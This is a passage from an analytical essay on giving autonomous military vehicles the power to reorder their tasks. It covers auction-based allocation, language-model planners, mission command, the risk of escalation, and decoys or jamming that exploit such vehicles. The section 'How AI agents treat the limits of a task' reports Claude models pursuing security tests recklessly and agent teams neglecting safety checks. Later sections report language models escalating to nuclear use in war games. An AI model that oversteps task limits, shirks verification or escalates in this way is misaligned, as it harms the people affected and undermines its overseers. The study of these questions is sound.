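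Stopping is a good response if somebody can answer. If the link is down, a boat that stops in the middle of the strait abandons all its tasks and may be in the way of other ships. The simulation's designers also avoided a difficult case by placing the zones so that they never boxed an aircraft in. Real limits can conflict. Suppose one rule keeps two boats with the supply ship and another sends the nearest boat to any vessel in distress. If only two boats are still working, the software may find no permitted plan unless somebody has decided in advance which rule takes priority.

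An order can combine limits with preferences. In Hepworth and colleagues' vignette, a ground robot is to favour concealment over speed, but must report if this adds more than 5% to its travel time. The preference lets the robot's software find a suitable route, and the threshold involves a person again when the delay gets too long.

### Sharing out tasks by auction

The calculation for a single boat does not determine which of the eight should go. Many robot teams decide this by auction. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced a version that the vehicles run without a central auctioneer.

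Each boat calculates how much a task would add to the value of its planned route and bids that amount. It adds the tasks it is bidding on to an ordered bundle, and the boats then exchange lists of the highest bids they have on record. A boat that is outbid on a task drops it, along with every task it added to the bundle afterwards, because it calculated the value of those later tasks as if it would also do the dropped one. It then bids again, and the rounds continue until the lists match. A new sonar contact can therefore change the plans of boats far away.

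*Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative* (Guillet, Grand and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an earthquake. A ground robot bids 10 to deliver medical supplies to survivors, and two drones bid 8 and 6. The ground robot wins because it is closest. But a human operator knows that the building is unstable and the ground robot is heavy, and neither fact went into the bids. Under the proposed scheme, the operator replaces the second drone's bid of 6 with a bid of 11, and the auction then gives that drone the job. The operator must be able to reach at least one robot in the team, but it can be any of them, because the robot that receives the new bid passes it on to the others.

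The standard auction also treats tasks as independent, as *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) points out. In escorting, however, the value of each boat depends on how many others stay. Suppose four boats are with the supply ship, and each correctly calculates that its own departure would cause a loss of 0.5 if the other three stay. All four detect the same object and all four leave. If the ship's chance of getting through falls to 0.5, the loss is 4.5, for a search that one boat could have done for a gain of 1.8. Whitten, Choi and colleagues, in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, extended the auction to tasks whose value depends on whether another task has been assigned. Vehicles in their version bid either optimistically or pessimistically about what the others will do.

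An auction should prevent the four boats from all leaving, but only if their messages arrive. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared several methods in simulation. In one experiment, four robots had to agree on how to divide ten places among themselves before setting off. With perfect communication, an auction method reached a stable agreement in 98 of 100 trials. When the simulation dropped half the messages, the same method assigned each place to exactly one robot in only 35 trials, and the agreement lasted in 9.

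Two methods that do not use auctions succeeded in all 100 trials even with half the messages missing. In one of them, every robot calculates the whole team's assignments from the same information, so the robots do not need to tell each other who is doing what. This is encouraging for a fleet that faces jamming. However, every robot in Lott and Honary's experiment knew all ten places from the start, while a boat in the strait may be the only one that has detected a new object. Robots already on the move also wasted effort when messages went missing, and even the best method averaged more than one visit per mission to a place another robot had already covered.

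### Planners built on language models

The methods described so far require people to write goals, rules and weights in a form that a computer can calculate with. Language-model planners, which developers have been trying out in 2025 and 2026, use the technology behind chatbots to produce a plan from an order in ordinary English and reports on the situation.

This removes much of the need for handwritten patterns. A language model might connect a possible mine with the morning ferries even if nobody had listed ferries as a factor. But a commander can't look up a 10 or a 6. The trade-off between escort and search comes from the model's training and the wording of the order, and a small change in wording may shift it. Nobody can work out in advance exactly what would make the boat stay, as they could with the figure of 36, so testers have to run many versions of the situation and see what the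 planner does. The model can write out reasons for its plan, but these may not be what produced it.

As a compromise, the language model can translate the order into goals and limits for a conventional planner to use. A person can check the translation before the boats leave. Either way, the purpose still comes from people. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes current systems as mostly reactive, driven by prompts, preset objectives or reward functions.

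### Wrong weights, false readings and decoys

Weights can become wrong when circumstances change. By the fifth day the supply ship may have unloaded, but if nobody has changed its weight, the boats will guard it as closely as when it was full. Weights can also be assigned to the wrong thing. The boat's calculation assigns a value to finding mines but does not include ferries. It would give the same 1.8 to an object in a channel that no ship uses, so the boat may do the right thing that night even though the ferries did not affect its decision.

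The probabilities matter as much as the weights. If the boat's departure would really cut the supply ship's chance to 0.75, the loss is 2.0 and the boat should stay. It should also stay if its sonar is so poor that a closer look would raise the chance of finding a mine only to 0.25, for a gain of 0.3. Software with the original estimates would send the boat off in both cases. In one run, a program by McKenney and Ruml started with the false assumption that there were no submarines, and kept the navy ship still to avoid the penalty for moving. It changed its plan only after submarines had attacked both cargo ships at once.

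Software would not misreport an aircraft's altitude under stress, as a sailor on the USS Vincennes did. But when an autonomous boat gets a faulty reading, there is nobody aboard to suggest another explanation.

An enemy can also create false readings on purpose. Someone who knows roughly how the boats set their priorities could drop cheap dummy mines in the ferry channel and draw escorts away from the supply ship. The rule in the Chesapeake Bay trials would be even easier to exploit, because anyone able to transmit sonar pings could drive the vehicle off its survey for as long as the pinging lasted. Designers can have the software lower its estimates after a few dummies, but then the enemy can hide a real mine among them. Decoys fool human crews too, but every boat in the fleet runs the same software, so a trick that works on one will probably work on all of them until somebody changes that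 software.

### What uncrewed systems did in 2025 and 2026

Public information about military autonomy often comes from manufacturers. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often seem to repeat the marketing of Palantir, a military software company, without scrutiny. It is also worth separating what an uncrewed aircraft did in a test from what its makers hope it will do.

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026), the service has connected autonomy software from two companies to two prototypes through a common, government-owned design. General Atomics announced the first semi-autonomous mission of one prototype, its YFQ-42A, in *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). The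 flight lasted more than four hours, and company officials said the aircraft had carried out its tasks "under supervised autonomy", as reported in Army Recognition's *General Atomics YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft completes first semi-autonomous mission* (2026).

Anduril's YFQ-44A flew with two companies' software on the same flight, according to the press release in Joint Forces News' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026). The aircraft took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Shield AI's software took over. *Anduril's YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI* (Cranny-Evans, 2026) adds that the test included a switch in the air to Anduril's own software. This changed which program flew the aircraft, which is different from changing the aircraft's priorities.

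The air force confirms that the tests are real, and Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* calls them semi-autonomous. The claims of success come mainly from the companies and, even if true, concern test points, which engineers set before take-off. Completing them shows that the software can fly the aircraft and carry out planned tasks. To demonstrate retasking, the aircraft would have to respond to something unplanned by switching tasks without an instruction from the ground.

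In Ukraine, weapons that continue alone after jamming cuts their link only finish the task they already have. Russia's V2U drone may be making a more serious decision if it picks its own target, but a drone on a one-way attack has only one task, so it has no priorities to reorder. Wood and colleagues treat terminal guidance, full autonomy and swarms as separate cases. Of these, swarms have the most use for a way to reassign tasks mid-mission.

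Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with its Magura drone boats, which operators steer by remote video. The Chesapeake Bay trials are better evidence than any of these weapons or flights that a vessel can drop a task by itself and later resume it, although they took place in or before 2018, in calm water, against a simulated enemy.

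## Can a machine be trusted with a mission as a subordinate officer is?

The Chesapeake Bay vehicle dropped a task and later resumed it, which is some of what a commander hopes for from a lieutenant. Robert Bunker, an American security scholar, doubted that such behaviour could make a machine a subordinate. In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020), a summary published in Small Wars Journal, he wrote that mission command is only for people commanding people. On this view, machines know nothing of fear, comradeship or self-sacrifice. AUSA, the US Army association that published the full paper, quotes his remark that no military theorist had imagined armed robots.

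Bunker rated machines "yes and no" on most principles of mission command. In 2026, Hepworth and colleagues reassessed the same principles and changed every "yes and no" to "yes".

| Principle | What it requires | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinate rely on each other | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Both see the problem, the purpose and the risks alike | Yes and no | Yes ("functional confidence") |
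| Commander's intent | The purpose guides action when orders no longer fit | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | Orders give the result and leave the method open | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | The subordinate acts unprompted but within the intent | Yes and no | Yes ("functionally bounded") |
| Risk acceptance | People take considered risks and act decisively | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | The subordinate can do the assigned task | Yes | Not reassessed |

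### Competence, orders and risk

Competence is the easiest principle to grant, because testers can give a boat the same task many times and count its successes. But an officer who passes a test in one harbour can usually handle a boat in another, while a machine's score is good evidence only for conditions like those of the test. McCallum, in The Forge, adds a difficulty with machines that keep learning in service. Air forces check aircraft and aircrew under separate systems, and a learning machine belongs partly to both. It might need regular retesting, as a pilot does, and someone authorised to approve the data it learns from.

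Mission orders suit planning software well because it is designed to work out the method. The fit gets worse as missions get broader, because broad missions contain tasks that nobody states, as Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge. A lieutenant escorting a supply ship knows without being told not to block the harbour entrance, but someone has to give the boats' software that rule or rely on the software to infer it.

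Both assessments say machines can accept risk because software can quantify risks and choose between them. This seems too generous. The escort boat's software estimated how much danger its departure would add, but the planners had already accepted that danger when they chose the weights. A machine can estimate a risk and stay within a tolerance, but someone else has to decide how much risk is worth taking.

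### Intent and understanding

The commander's intent gives the purpose of a task, whereas weights of 10 and 6 specify only how much each task counts. Hepworth and colleagues suggest writing the intent in a formal vocabulary that covers roles, effects, constraints and the justifications that a list of weights lacks.

American forces hope to use ordinary language instead. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) offers $100 million for software that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, says he wants people to "work the way they already command" rather than click through menus (Defense One, 2026).

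A commander cannot check whether a language model understands the purpose of a mission as easily as General Grant could check whether General Sherman did. An officer who can restate the aim in his own words has most likely understood it, but language models restate aims fluently whether or not they go on to pursue them.

Hepworth and colleagues write that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, usually with questionnaires, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". This is hard to reconcile with their "yes" for shared understanding. They attach the phrase "functional confidence" to that verdict, but the phrase describes the commander's attitude to the machine, and a commander could have this confidence in a machine that had badly misunderstood the mission.

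### A wounded soldier and a fallen tree

The new verdicts rest largely on Hepworth and colleagues' fictional vignette of the ground robot that must report any delay of more than 5%. The robot carries an unconscious soldier to surgery because enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. It offers three routes, and the commander chooses a partly covered one.

On the way, the robot raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3%, so it carries on and sends a short message. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The robot sends a request that does not get through, and it takes the detour without an answer. The commander receives the news partway through and approves.

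A lieutenant who acted as the robot did would have met the US Army manual's standard for departing from an order. The robot tried to call, would have lost time by waiting, acted towards the purpose of the order and reported back. But the robot, the tree and the happy ending are all invented. The vignette illustrates what is meant by disciplined initiative in a machine, but it cannot show that any machine has it. The case is also an easy one. If the detour had run past a building where families were sheltering, the commander would have had more serious concerns than the time limit, and the order did not mention civilians.

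It turned out that the robot could relax the 5% limit when it lost contact. An officer who has served under a commander for a year knows which of that commander's limits are firm, but for a machine, somebody has to mark each limit as firm or flexible. If the software treats every limit as firm, the wounded soldier is left waiting beside the tree, but if it relaxes limits whenever the link fails, an enemy can loosen them at will by jamming the link.

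### From confidence to command

Nobody in this debate expects a machine to trust its commander. In one respect this matters little, because software does not need to believe that a superior will forgive an honest mistake. The commander's reason for trusting the machine matters more.

McCallum borrows a definition of trust as positive expectations of someone combined with a willingness to be vulnerable to them. Hepworth and colleagues replace trust with confidence, a one-way expectation that the machine will perform reliably within set bounds. They write that confidence "can possibly be sufficient" in their vignette if the machine stays reliable and people keep oversight, though they are less cautious in their table, which has a column of yes answers.

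Their argument is weakest where it moves from confidence to command. Testing gives a commander confidence about situations the testers anticipated, but commanders delegate judgement largely to handle situations nobody anticipated. A commander has some reason to expect a lieutenant to decide well in those situations, because the lieutenant has lived among people, shares most of the commander's ideas about what matters and will suffer for a bad mistake. None of this guarantees a good decision, as Corn pointed out about soldiers in general. With a machine, most of the assurance has to come from limits on what it can choose. If the commander could accept every arrangement of the eight boats that the software can choose, the commander can let it choose without knowing which arrangement it will pick. This is a sound basis for delegating routes, sensor use and perhaps the order of a few tasks, but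 a much weaker one for delegating an open-ended mission.

Commanders can also be confident for bad reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps close to the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its programming gives extra weight to familiar data when it picks which radio beacon to follow. The soldiers come to think of it as a loyal dog, so they would rely on it in just the situations where the quirk might lead it somewhere else.

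Too little trust can also do harm. In *From Tools to Teammates*, a study based on interviews with 17 Australian Army officers, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) recall that French tanks in 1940 were in many respects better than German ones. But French officers doubted that short-service conscripts could carry out attacks, so they dismissed the kind of fast armoured offensive that Germany then used to defeat them.

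### The case for meaningful human command

For years, much of the argument about autonomous weapons has centred on meaningful human control, the demand that people understand and control a weapon well enough to be responsible for its effects. Hepworth and colleagues find four recurring elements in definitions of the term: trained operators, a way to intervene in time, thorough testing and a system of accountability. They propose replacing meaningful human control with meaningful human command, in which people direct a machine as they would a subordinate, by stating their intent and setting limits rather than supervising it directly. Kate Devitt had introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a scheme of instructions written in advance.

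They argue that constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which the enemy can attack. Supervision also slows the machine down, so an armed force that has paid for autonomy loses much of its benefit. They add that armed forces already assign responsibility through command, so an admiral is responsible for a ship even though someone else steers it.

The proposal has more in common with meaningful human control than its name suggests, since both depend on training, testing and accountability. They differ over intervention, mostly over what should happen when it is impossible. If the link to the eight boats is down all night, the team ashore cannot control them in the strict sense. Its commander can keep them in port, have them stop whenever the link fails, or send them out with a purpose and limits. That is a good argument for setting intent and limits beforehand, but the software may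 still misinterpret the intent.

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, treats an autonomous weapon as a munition that a commander releases, not as a subordinate. Deveraux argues that people exercise judgement when they design the weapon, give it a mission and choose when and where to use it. A trained staff that has planned a lawful attack has therefore supplied the judgement that the launch requires. This account has the considerable advantage of not requiring the machine to understand anything.

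The account works best for a weapon that hunts one kind of target in one area for an hour. When a commander releases autonomous boats for six days with three tasks and permission to reorder them, that decision determines much less of what the boats will do, and by the fourth day the commander may not know which task any boat is doing. The boats need more guidance than a missile does, even though they are far less capable than a lieutenant.

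### When the intent runs out

British officers have long complained that modern communications let distant superiors meddle in tactics. Kenneth Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, warned in 2015 that AI would strain mission command in the opposite way, by giving commanders less say over how a subordinate interprets and carries out their intent. A machine may act too fast for anyone to steer it, and an intent written beforehand may not cover everything it could do. People also tend to discover what they want, and how hard they will fight for it, only as events unfold. A commander can step in to correct the machine, but that slows it down, which could be fatal against an enemy with equally fast machines. Payne still expected armed forces to adopt such weapons and thought that trying to outlaw them was no answer.

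Boats in the strait move slowly enough that a team with a working radio has time to object, so speed is not the main problem. The problem of undiscovered goals still applies in full, because the planners may learn how much they care about the ferries only when something like a mine turns up in the ferry channel. A lieutenant would face the same gap in the instructions and would fill it by guessing what the commander would say.

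Language models may also guess rather well. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) considers this ability the danger. The paper is about agents, which are language models that plan steps, use tools, check the results and try again. In one example, a commander believes that a hostage is on one of several trucks and tells the agent to work out which. The agent decides which sensors to point, how to reconcile conflicting reports and when it has enough evidence. In another, an agent told to keep air superiority over a sector sets its own sub-goals and reorders them when a new radar track appears.

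Initiative and interpretation have then passed from people to software, and Davidovic argues that any judgement people exercise in that part of the process no longer has much effect. Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use some of these agents in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, particularly to combine sensor data and manage battles, but accepts that the extent of such use is unclear.

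Mission command is also meant to pass initiative and interpretation downwards. Captain Rogers on the USS *Vincennes* was already relying on other people's interpretation of the radar. Davidovic's objection therefore holds only if delegating to an agent differs from delegating to a lieutenant. It does, because a lieutenant is a person who can judge that the aim is not worth the harm, and when the commander delegates to an agent, there may be nobody making that judgement. This matters a great deal if the agent is working out who is on a truck, and much less if it is choosing a route round a fishing fleet.

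### Ramos's firefight

In August 2009, Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes the twentieth hour of a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

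Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting machines make the lethal decision in close ground combat because "AI computes; it does not judge". A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers try to work out the child's intent, while software compares patterns. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less ambiguous.

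The firefight is poor evidence for this position, because a person made the decision and got it wrong. It doesn't favour machines either. By Ramos's account everything pointed the same way, so software with the same intercepts and reports would quite possibly have recommended firing too. A machine would have helped only if it had other information or had noticed a conflict that the platoon missed. The case does show how convincing several reports can be when they agree, even if they are all mistaken, as on the *Vincennes*. It also shows a person taking responsibility after an error, as Ramos told the commander at once that the decision was his own.

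Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who perceives accurately and understands rationally. Ramos's platoon did not match that soldier, despite its elite training and air support. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies to Heller that the comparison misses the point, and that the issue to scrutinise is a machine taking over a role that people had understood to rest on human judgement. That concern is a reason for caution even if machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers, but a commander cannot use it to determine whether they do.

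Ramos's argument from clutter is stronger than the story, and it can be tested place by place. The strait would be a hard case because, although it is at sea, its ferries, fishing boats and supply ship make it more like a street than the open ocean is.

### How AI agents treat the limits of a task

In September 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude models that had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It said the models kept to their assigned exercise but pursued it recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. A subordinate that behaves this way does harm in order to carry out the mission.

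Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found agents that kept to their tasks and did too little. They had Claude models build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements. A single agent did all the work in some runs, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

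The teams' decisions would have let more patients die. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A model's record on one task was therefore a poor guide to its teams' behaviour on another.

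Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would miss dying patients and to try to fix it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours statistically, 84% of the gap disappeared. The explanation fit the news task less well.

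Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give the agents a written statement of the safety requirements and make one agent, the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. The written statement alone helped modestly, apparently by making agents more cautious, but they still looked mainly at their own parts and checked the whole program no more often than before. This is a reason to doubt that a shared statement of intent will produce disciplined initiative in machines.

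People do this too, as the second-in-command of the USS *Stark* did. The experiments compared teams of agents with single agents and included no human teams, so they don't show how machines compare with officers.

How far these results apply to military systems depends on the software. A planner that maximises weighted goals has no way to treat a problem as someone else's responsibility, although the four escort boats that all left the supply ship at once had a similar fault in their calculations. The results apply more directly to the language-model software that the Pentagon's prize may produce, especially if each boat carries its own agent. But the evidence comes from one company's models doing office work, with no enemy and no faulty sonar.

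It is still enough to suggest that an armed force should test the eight boats together, since a boat that behaves well alone may not behave well in a fleet. The force should also make one boat's software responsible for the whole mission, and decide before departure which boat takes over if that one loses its connection to the network.

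## How does strategic planning change when units can reorder their tasks?

The eight boats would be part of a larger plan that also covers the aircraft above them, the depot that fuels them and the ship they escort. Its planners need to know roughly what the boats will be doing on any given day. If the boats can reorder their tasks, this is harder to predict, both for the planners and for other countries' forces watching the boats.

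### How planners divide up forces now

Planning starts from objectives. If a government wants a strait kept open, its commanders turn that into aims a force can achieve, such as keeping a ferry channel free of mines. They then divide the available forces among those aims. Air forces call this step apportionment, and the overall commander expresses it as priorities or percentages, such as half of all flights for protecting ships. The boats might start with four on escort, two searching for mines and two watching shipping.

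The American air tasking order comes out of a cycle that usually takes about three days. The staff choose targets based on the commander's guidance, match aircraft and weapons to them, write the order and send it to the squadrons. After the flights, they assess the results, which influence the guidance for a later order. While crews fly today's order, the staff are working on the next few, so a squadron that changes its task can disrupt arrangements planners made days earlier for other units.

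Planners expect surprises, so they also build decision points and reserves into the plan. A decision point is a time or place where they expect the commander to have to choose between courses of action. For example, when the supply ship reaches the narrowest part of the strait, the commander may have to choose between waiting for the mine search and pressing on. A reserve is a force the commander keeps free of other tasks, ready to exploit a success or rescue a failure.

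### Ranking objectives before anyone sails

People can work from a loose ranking of objectives because somebody will settle conflicts as they arise. A loose ranking also makes a plan easier to agree on. A defence ministry and a transport ministry can both sign a plan that calls the supply ship and the ferries vital, though neither would want its own concern ranked second.

Before boats that can reorder their own tasks leave, planners have to settle how much of one objective they would give up for another, and when that should change. A list in order of importance is not enough, because the software compares weighted gains and losses. Planners might set the escort task's weight to fall from 10 to 2 once the supply ship has unloaded. They would then be making a decision that the commander would otherwise have made on the fifth day, with more information.

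Setting the weights ashore gives the right people time to think and argue about the trade-off. But it also puts the trade-off in writing, and an enemy who obtained the weights would learn what the government was prepared to sacrifice first.

### A plan as a set of permitted responses

A conventional plan for the boats is close to a timetable. Once the boats can retask themselves, the plan becomes a set of possible arrangements, and the commander must find even the worst of them acceptable.

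If the boats are interchangeable and each is always on one of the three tasks, there are 45 ways to divide them. Requiring at least two boats on escort cuts this to 28, and also requiring at least one on each of the other tasks cuts it to 15. A commander could look through 15 arrangements in a few minutes and reject any that seemed unacceptable.

The job is much harder when planners must account for changes over time. If the software redivides the fleet every six hours, it does so 24 times in six days, and the number of possible sequences of arrangements has 29 digits. A sequence can be bad even if every arrangement in it is acceptable. For example, it might leave a single boat on the mine search for the whole mission. Planners therefore also need limits on duration, such as requiring at least three boats to search for six hours of every day.

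Commanders already set limits on what their subordinates may do. *Autonomy and the Future Force* (Massie, 2016), by a Royal Air Force officer, argues for delegating to machines in a similar way. Massie notes that subordinates ask for guidance when they near the limits of their authority, and he wants machines to do the same. He would give machines the most freedom in repetitive work such as base logistics and the least where a thinking enemy makes events unpredictable, though he would let a missile battery fire by itself in an area cleared of friendly forces. His rule is sensible but hard to apply to the boats, because he would supervise them most closely near an enemy, where the radio is most likely to fail.

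### Fuel, reserves and a headquarters in the dark

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a boat burns 300 litres of fuel a day on escort, 200 on the mine search and 100 watching shipping. The starting division burns 1,800 litres a day. With at least two boats on escort and one on each other task, the fleet could burn between 1,300 and 2,100 litres a day. To cover the highest use, the depot needs 12,600 litres for the six days instead of 10,800, a sixth more. It also has to get the fuel to wherever the boats end up.

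A commander who wants a reserve has to keep some boats out of the auction, even though the software would count them as wasted. Any boat can leave its task to fill a gap, but once it has sent itself somewhere it is no longer available to the commander, and software that assigns boats to useful work will rarely leave one idle.

When the link fails, headquarters may know which arrangements it has permitted but not which one the boats have adopted. This matters most to other units. A patrol aircraft may be covering a search that the boats have left, and the captain of the supply ship may find two escorts where the plan promised four. Planners can reduce the uncertainty by having the boats return to their original division of tasks at noon each day or send one boat back into radio range to report. Either measure takes boats away from the tasks the software ranked most urgent.

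### The pull towards central control

Armed forces could avoid some of these problems by keeping the decisions at headquarters. In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) describe how networks encourage this even without autonomous machines. Distant headquarters receive live pictures from the battlefield, so a senior leader can watch a small unit and give it orders directly. They compare this to a coach becoming a chess player. They fear that leaders will bypass both their own expert staffs and the commanders in between, who turn strategy into campaigns. They also think leaders with such tools may start preventive wars because they can, even when they do not have to.

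There is still a reasonable case for central control. The team ashore may not know that diplomats are meeting that evening, or that another fleet needs the patrol aircraft more. A minister can weigh such things and has to answer to voters for the result.

Some of the objections to leaders steering units directly are practical. A leader who steers eight boats neglects the rest of the war, as Moltke warned, and the enemy can attack the link. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a modified tabletop game between American and Russian companies, in which opponents could exploit remotely operated armoured vehicles more easily than autonomous or crewed ones. Simonetti and Tripodi add that a detailed picture makes a battle look more certain than it is. Massie sees the main obstacle to handing authority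 to dispersed forces as cultural, because doing so is "antithetical to our current practice".

Boats that retask themselves can strengthen both tendencies. An order to people passes through several officers, who adapt it to what they know, but a national headquarters can send weights straight to all eight boats. The boats then act without asking anyone, but on priorities that a few distant people set for the whole fleet. To keep the benefits of mission command, the headquarters would have to let the team ashore, who know the strait, change those weights within limits.

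### When a change of task looks like an attack

Suppose the ferry channel runs close to a neighbouring country's naval base. On the night of the sonar contact, the neighbour's radar operators, who know nothing about the mine, see several uncrewed boats leave a supply ship and head towards their coast. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread an airliner flying inside its normal corridor, and the boats' behaviour would be much stranger. If the neighbour's commander telephones to ask what the boats are doing, the team ashore cannot answer because its link is down.

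Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately without realising how seriously the other will take it. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that systems that cannot interpret context could cause it, and gives the example of uncrewed vessels used for deception.

Agreed signals might help. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran a tabletop game with the Hoover Institution about encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that CNAS found the existing rules of the road inadequate for such craft. The players concluded that the United States should adopt new safety protocols even if China refused or cheated. Under such a protocol, the boats could broadcast a standard message when they change task, though the message would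 also show an enemy when the escort was weak.

The danger grows if the neighbour's boats also retask themselves. Suppose each side's software always keeps one more boat at a meeting point than the other side has there. One boat meets one boat, the first fleet sends a second, the neighbour increases its own to three, and this continues until one side has no more to send. The first fleet would stop at five because it must keep minimum numbers of boats on escort and mine search. Neither government would have ordered a confrontation, and each rule looks harmless on its own, so a navy that tested only its own boats would miss the problem. CNAS (2021) worried about faster versions of this, in which combat outpaces people and they lose control of escalation and of ending a war.

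Political limits can also change while the boats are out of contact. In January 1815 British and American armies fought at New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news was still crossing the Atlantic. Similarly, a government that agreed on the third day to keep uncrewed boats ten miles from the neighbour's coast could not tell the boats until the link returned. Planners can put an expiry time on sensitive permissions, so that boats that have heard nothing for 12 hours stay away from the coast. But an enemy could then keep them out of the ferry channel by jamming the link.

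### War games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, reported on a war game in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, describes the game move by move. Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise, but China only watched. China's AI later sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the American side saw no point in it. When the blockade failed, China's submarines began unrestricted operations and sank an uncrewed cargo ship, and China shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting them. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China responded with a full missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew.

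RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The role of speed is less clear in the foundation's account. The American side could not interpret a machine's decision, China may have thought it safe to destroy uncrewed craft, and the allies deliberately sank the submarine. RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and most of the craft at the front are uncrewed. The American and Japanese approach was closer to this, but it also left the initiative with China. A single game cannot establish how often these events would happen.

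Other games with human players give less reason for alarm. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* ran a randomised trial with experienced players in 2023 and found that a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI team and a human team each advised on a crisis over Taiwan. The AI team was more cautious and China invaded, whereas China backed down against the human team, which was more aggressive early on. One pair of games proves little, but it is a reminder that the more cautious side does not always get the more peaceful result.

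### War games between language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight invented nations. Most of the five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

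Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The study ran 21 games, with 329 turns in total. The models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and never chose any of the eight concessions. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those cases the simulation had randomly raised a lesser choice to the top level.

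The games included such accidents by design, and the opponent saw only the raised action, so it could not tell an accident from a decision, much as the neighbour's radar operators could not tell a mine search from an attack. Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in every game with one, though other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed. Even so, tests of a language-model planner for a six-day mission should run through the sixth day, to show how it plans as the deadline approaches.

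Payne found the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The rules make it less puzzling. Each turn, the side that had acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the gap in force, and a large enough territorial lead won the game, so a player that conceded would usually lose ground.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result with a game that let AI players make any move they could describe. The players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. With no set goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave that side the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, it used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times and do not know whether the goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference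 from Payne's results. If the goal matters, planners face a trade-off, because software needs explicit objectives to reorder tasks, but those objectives could make it more likely to escalate.

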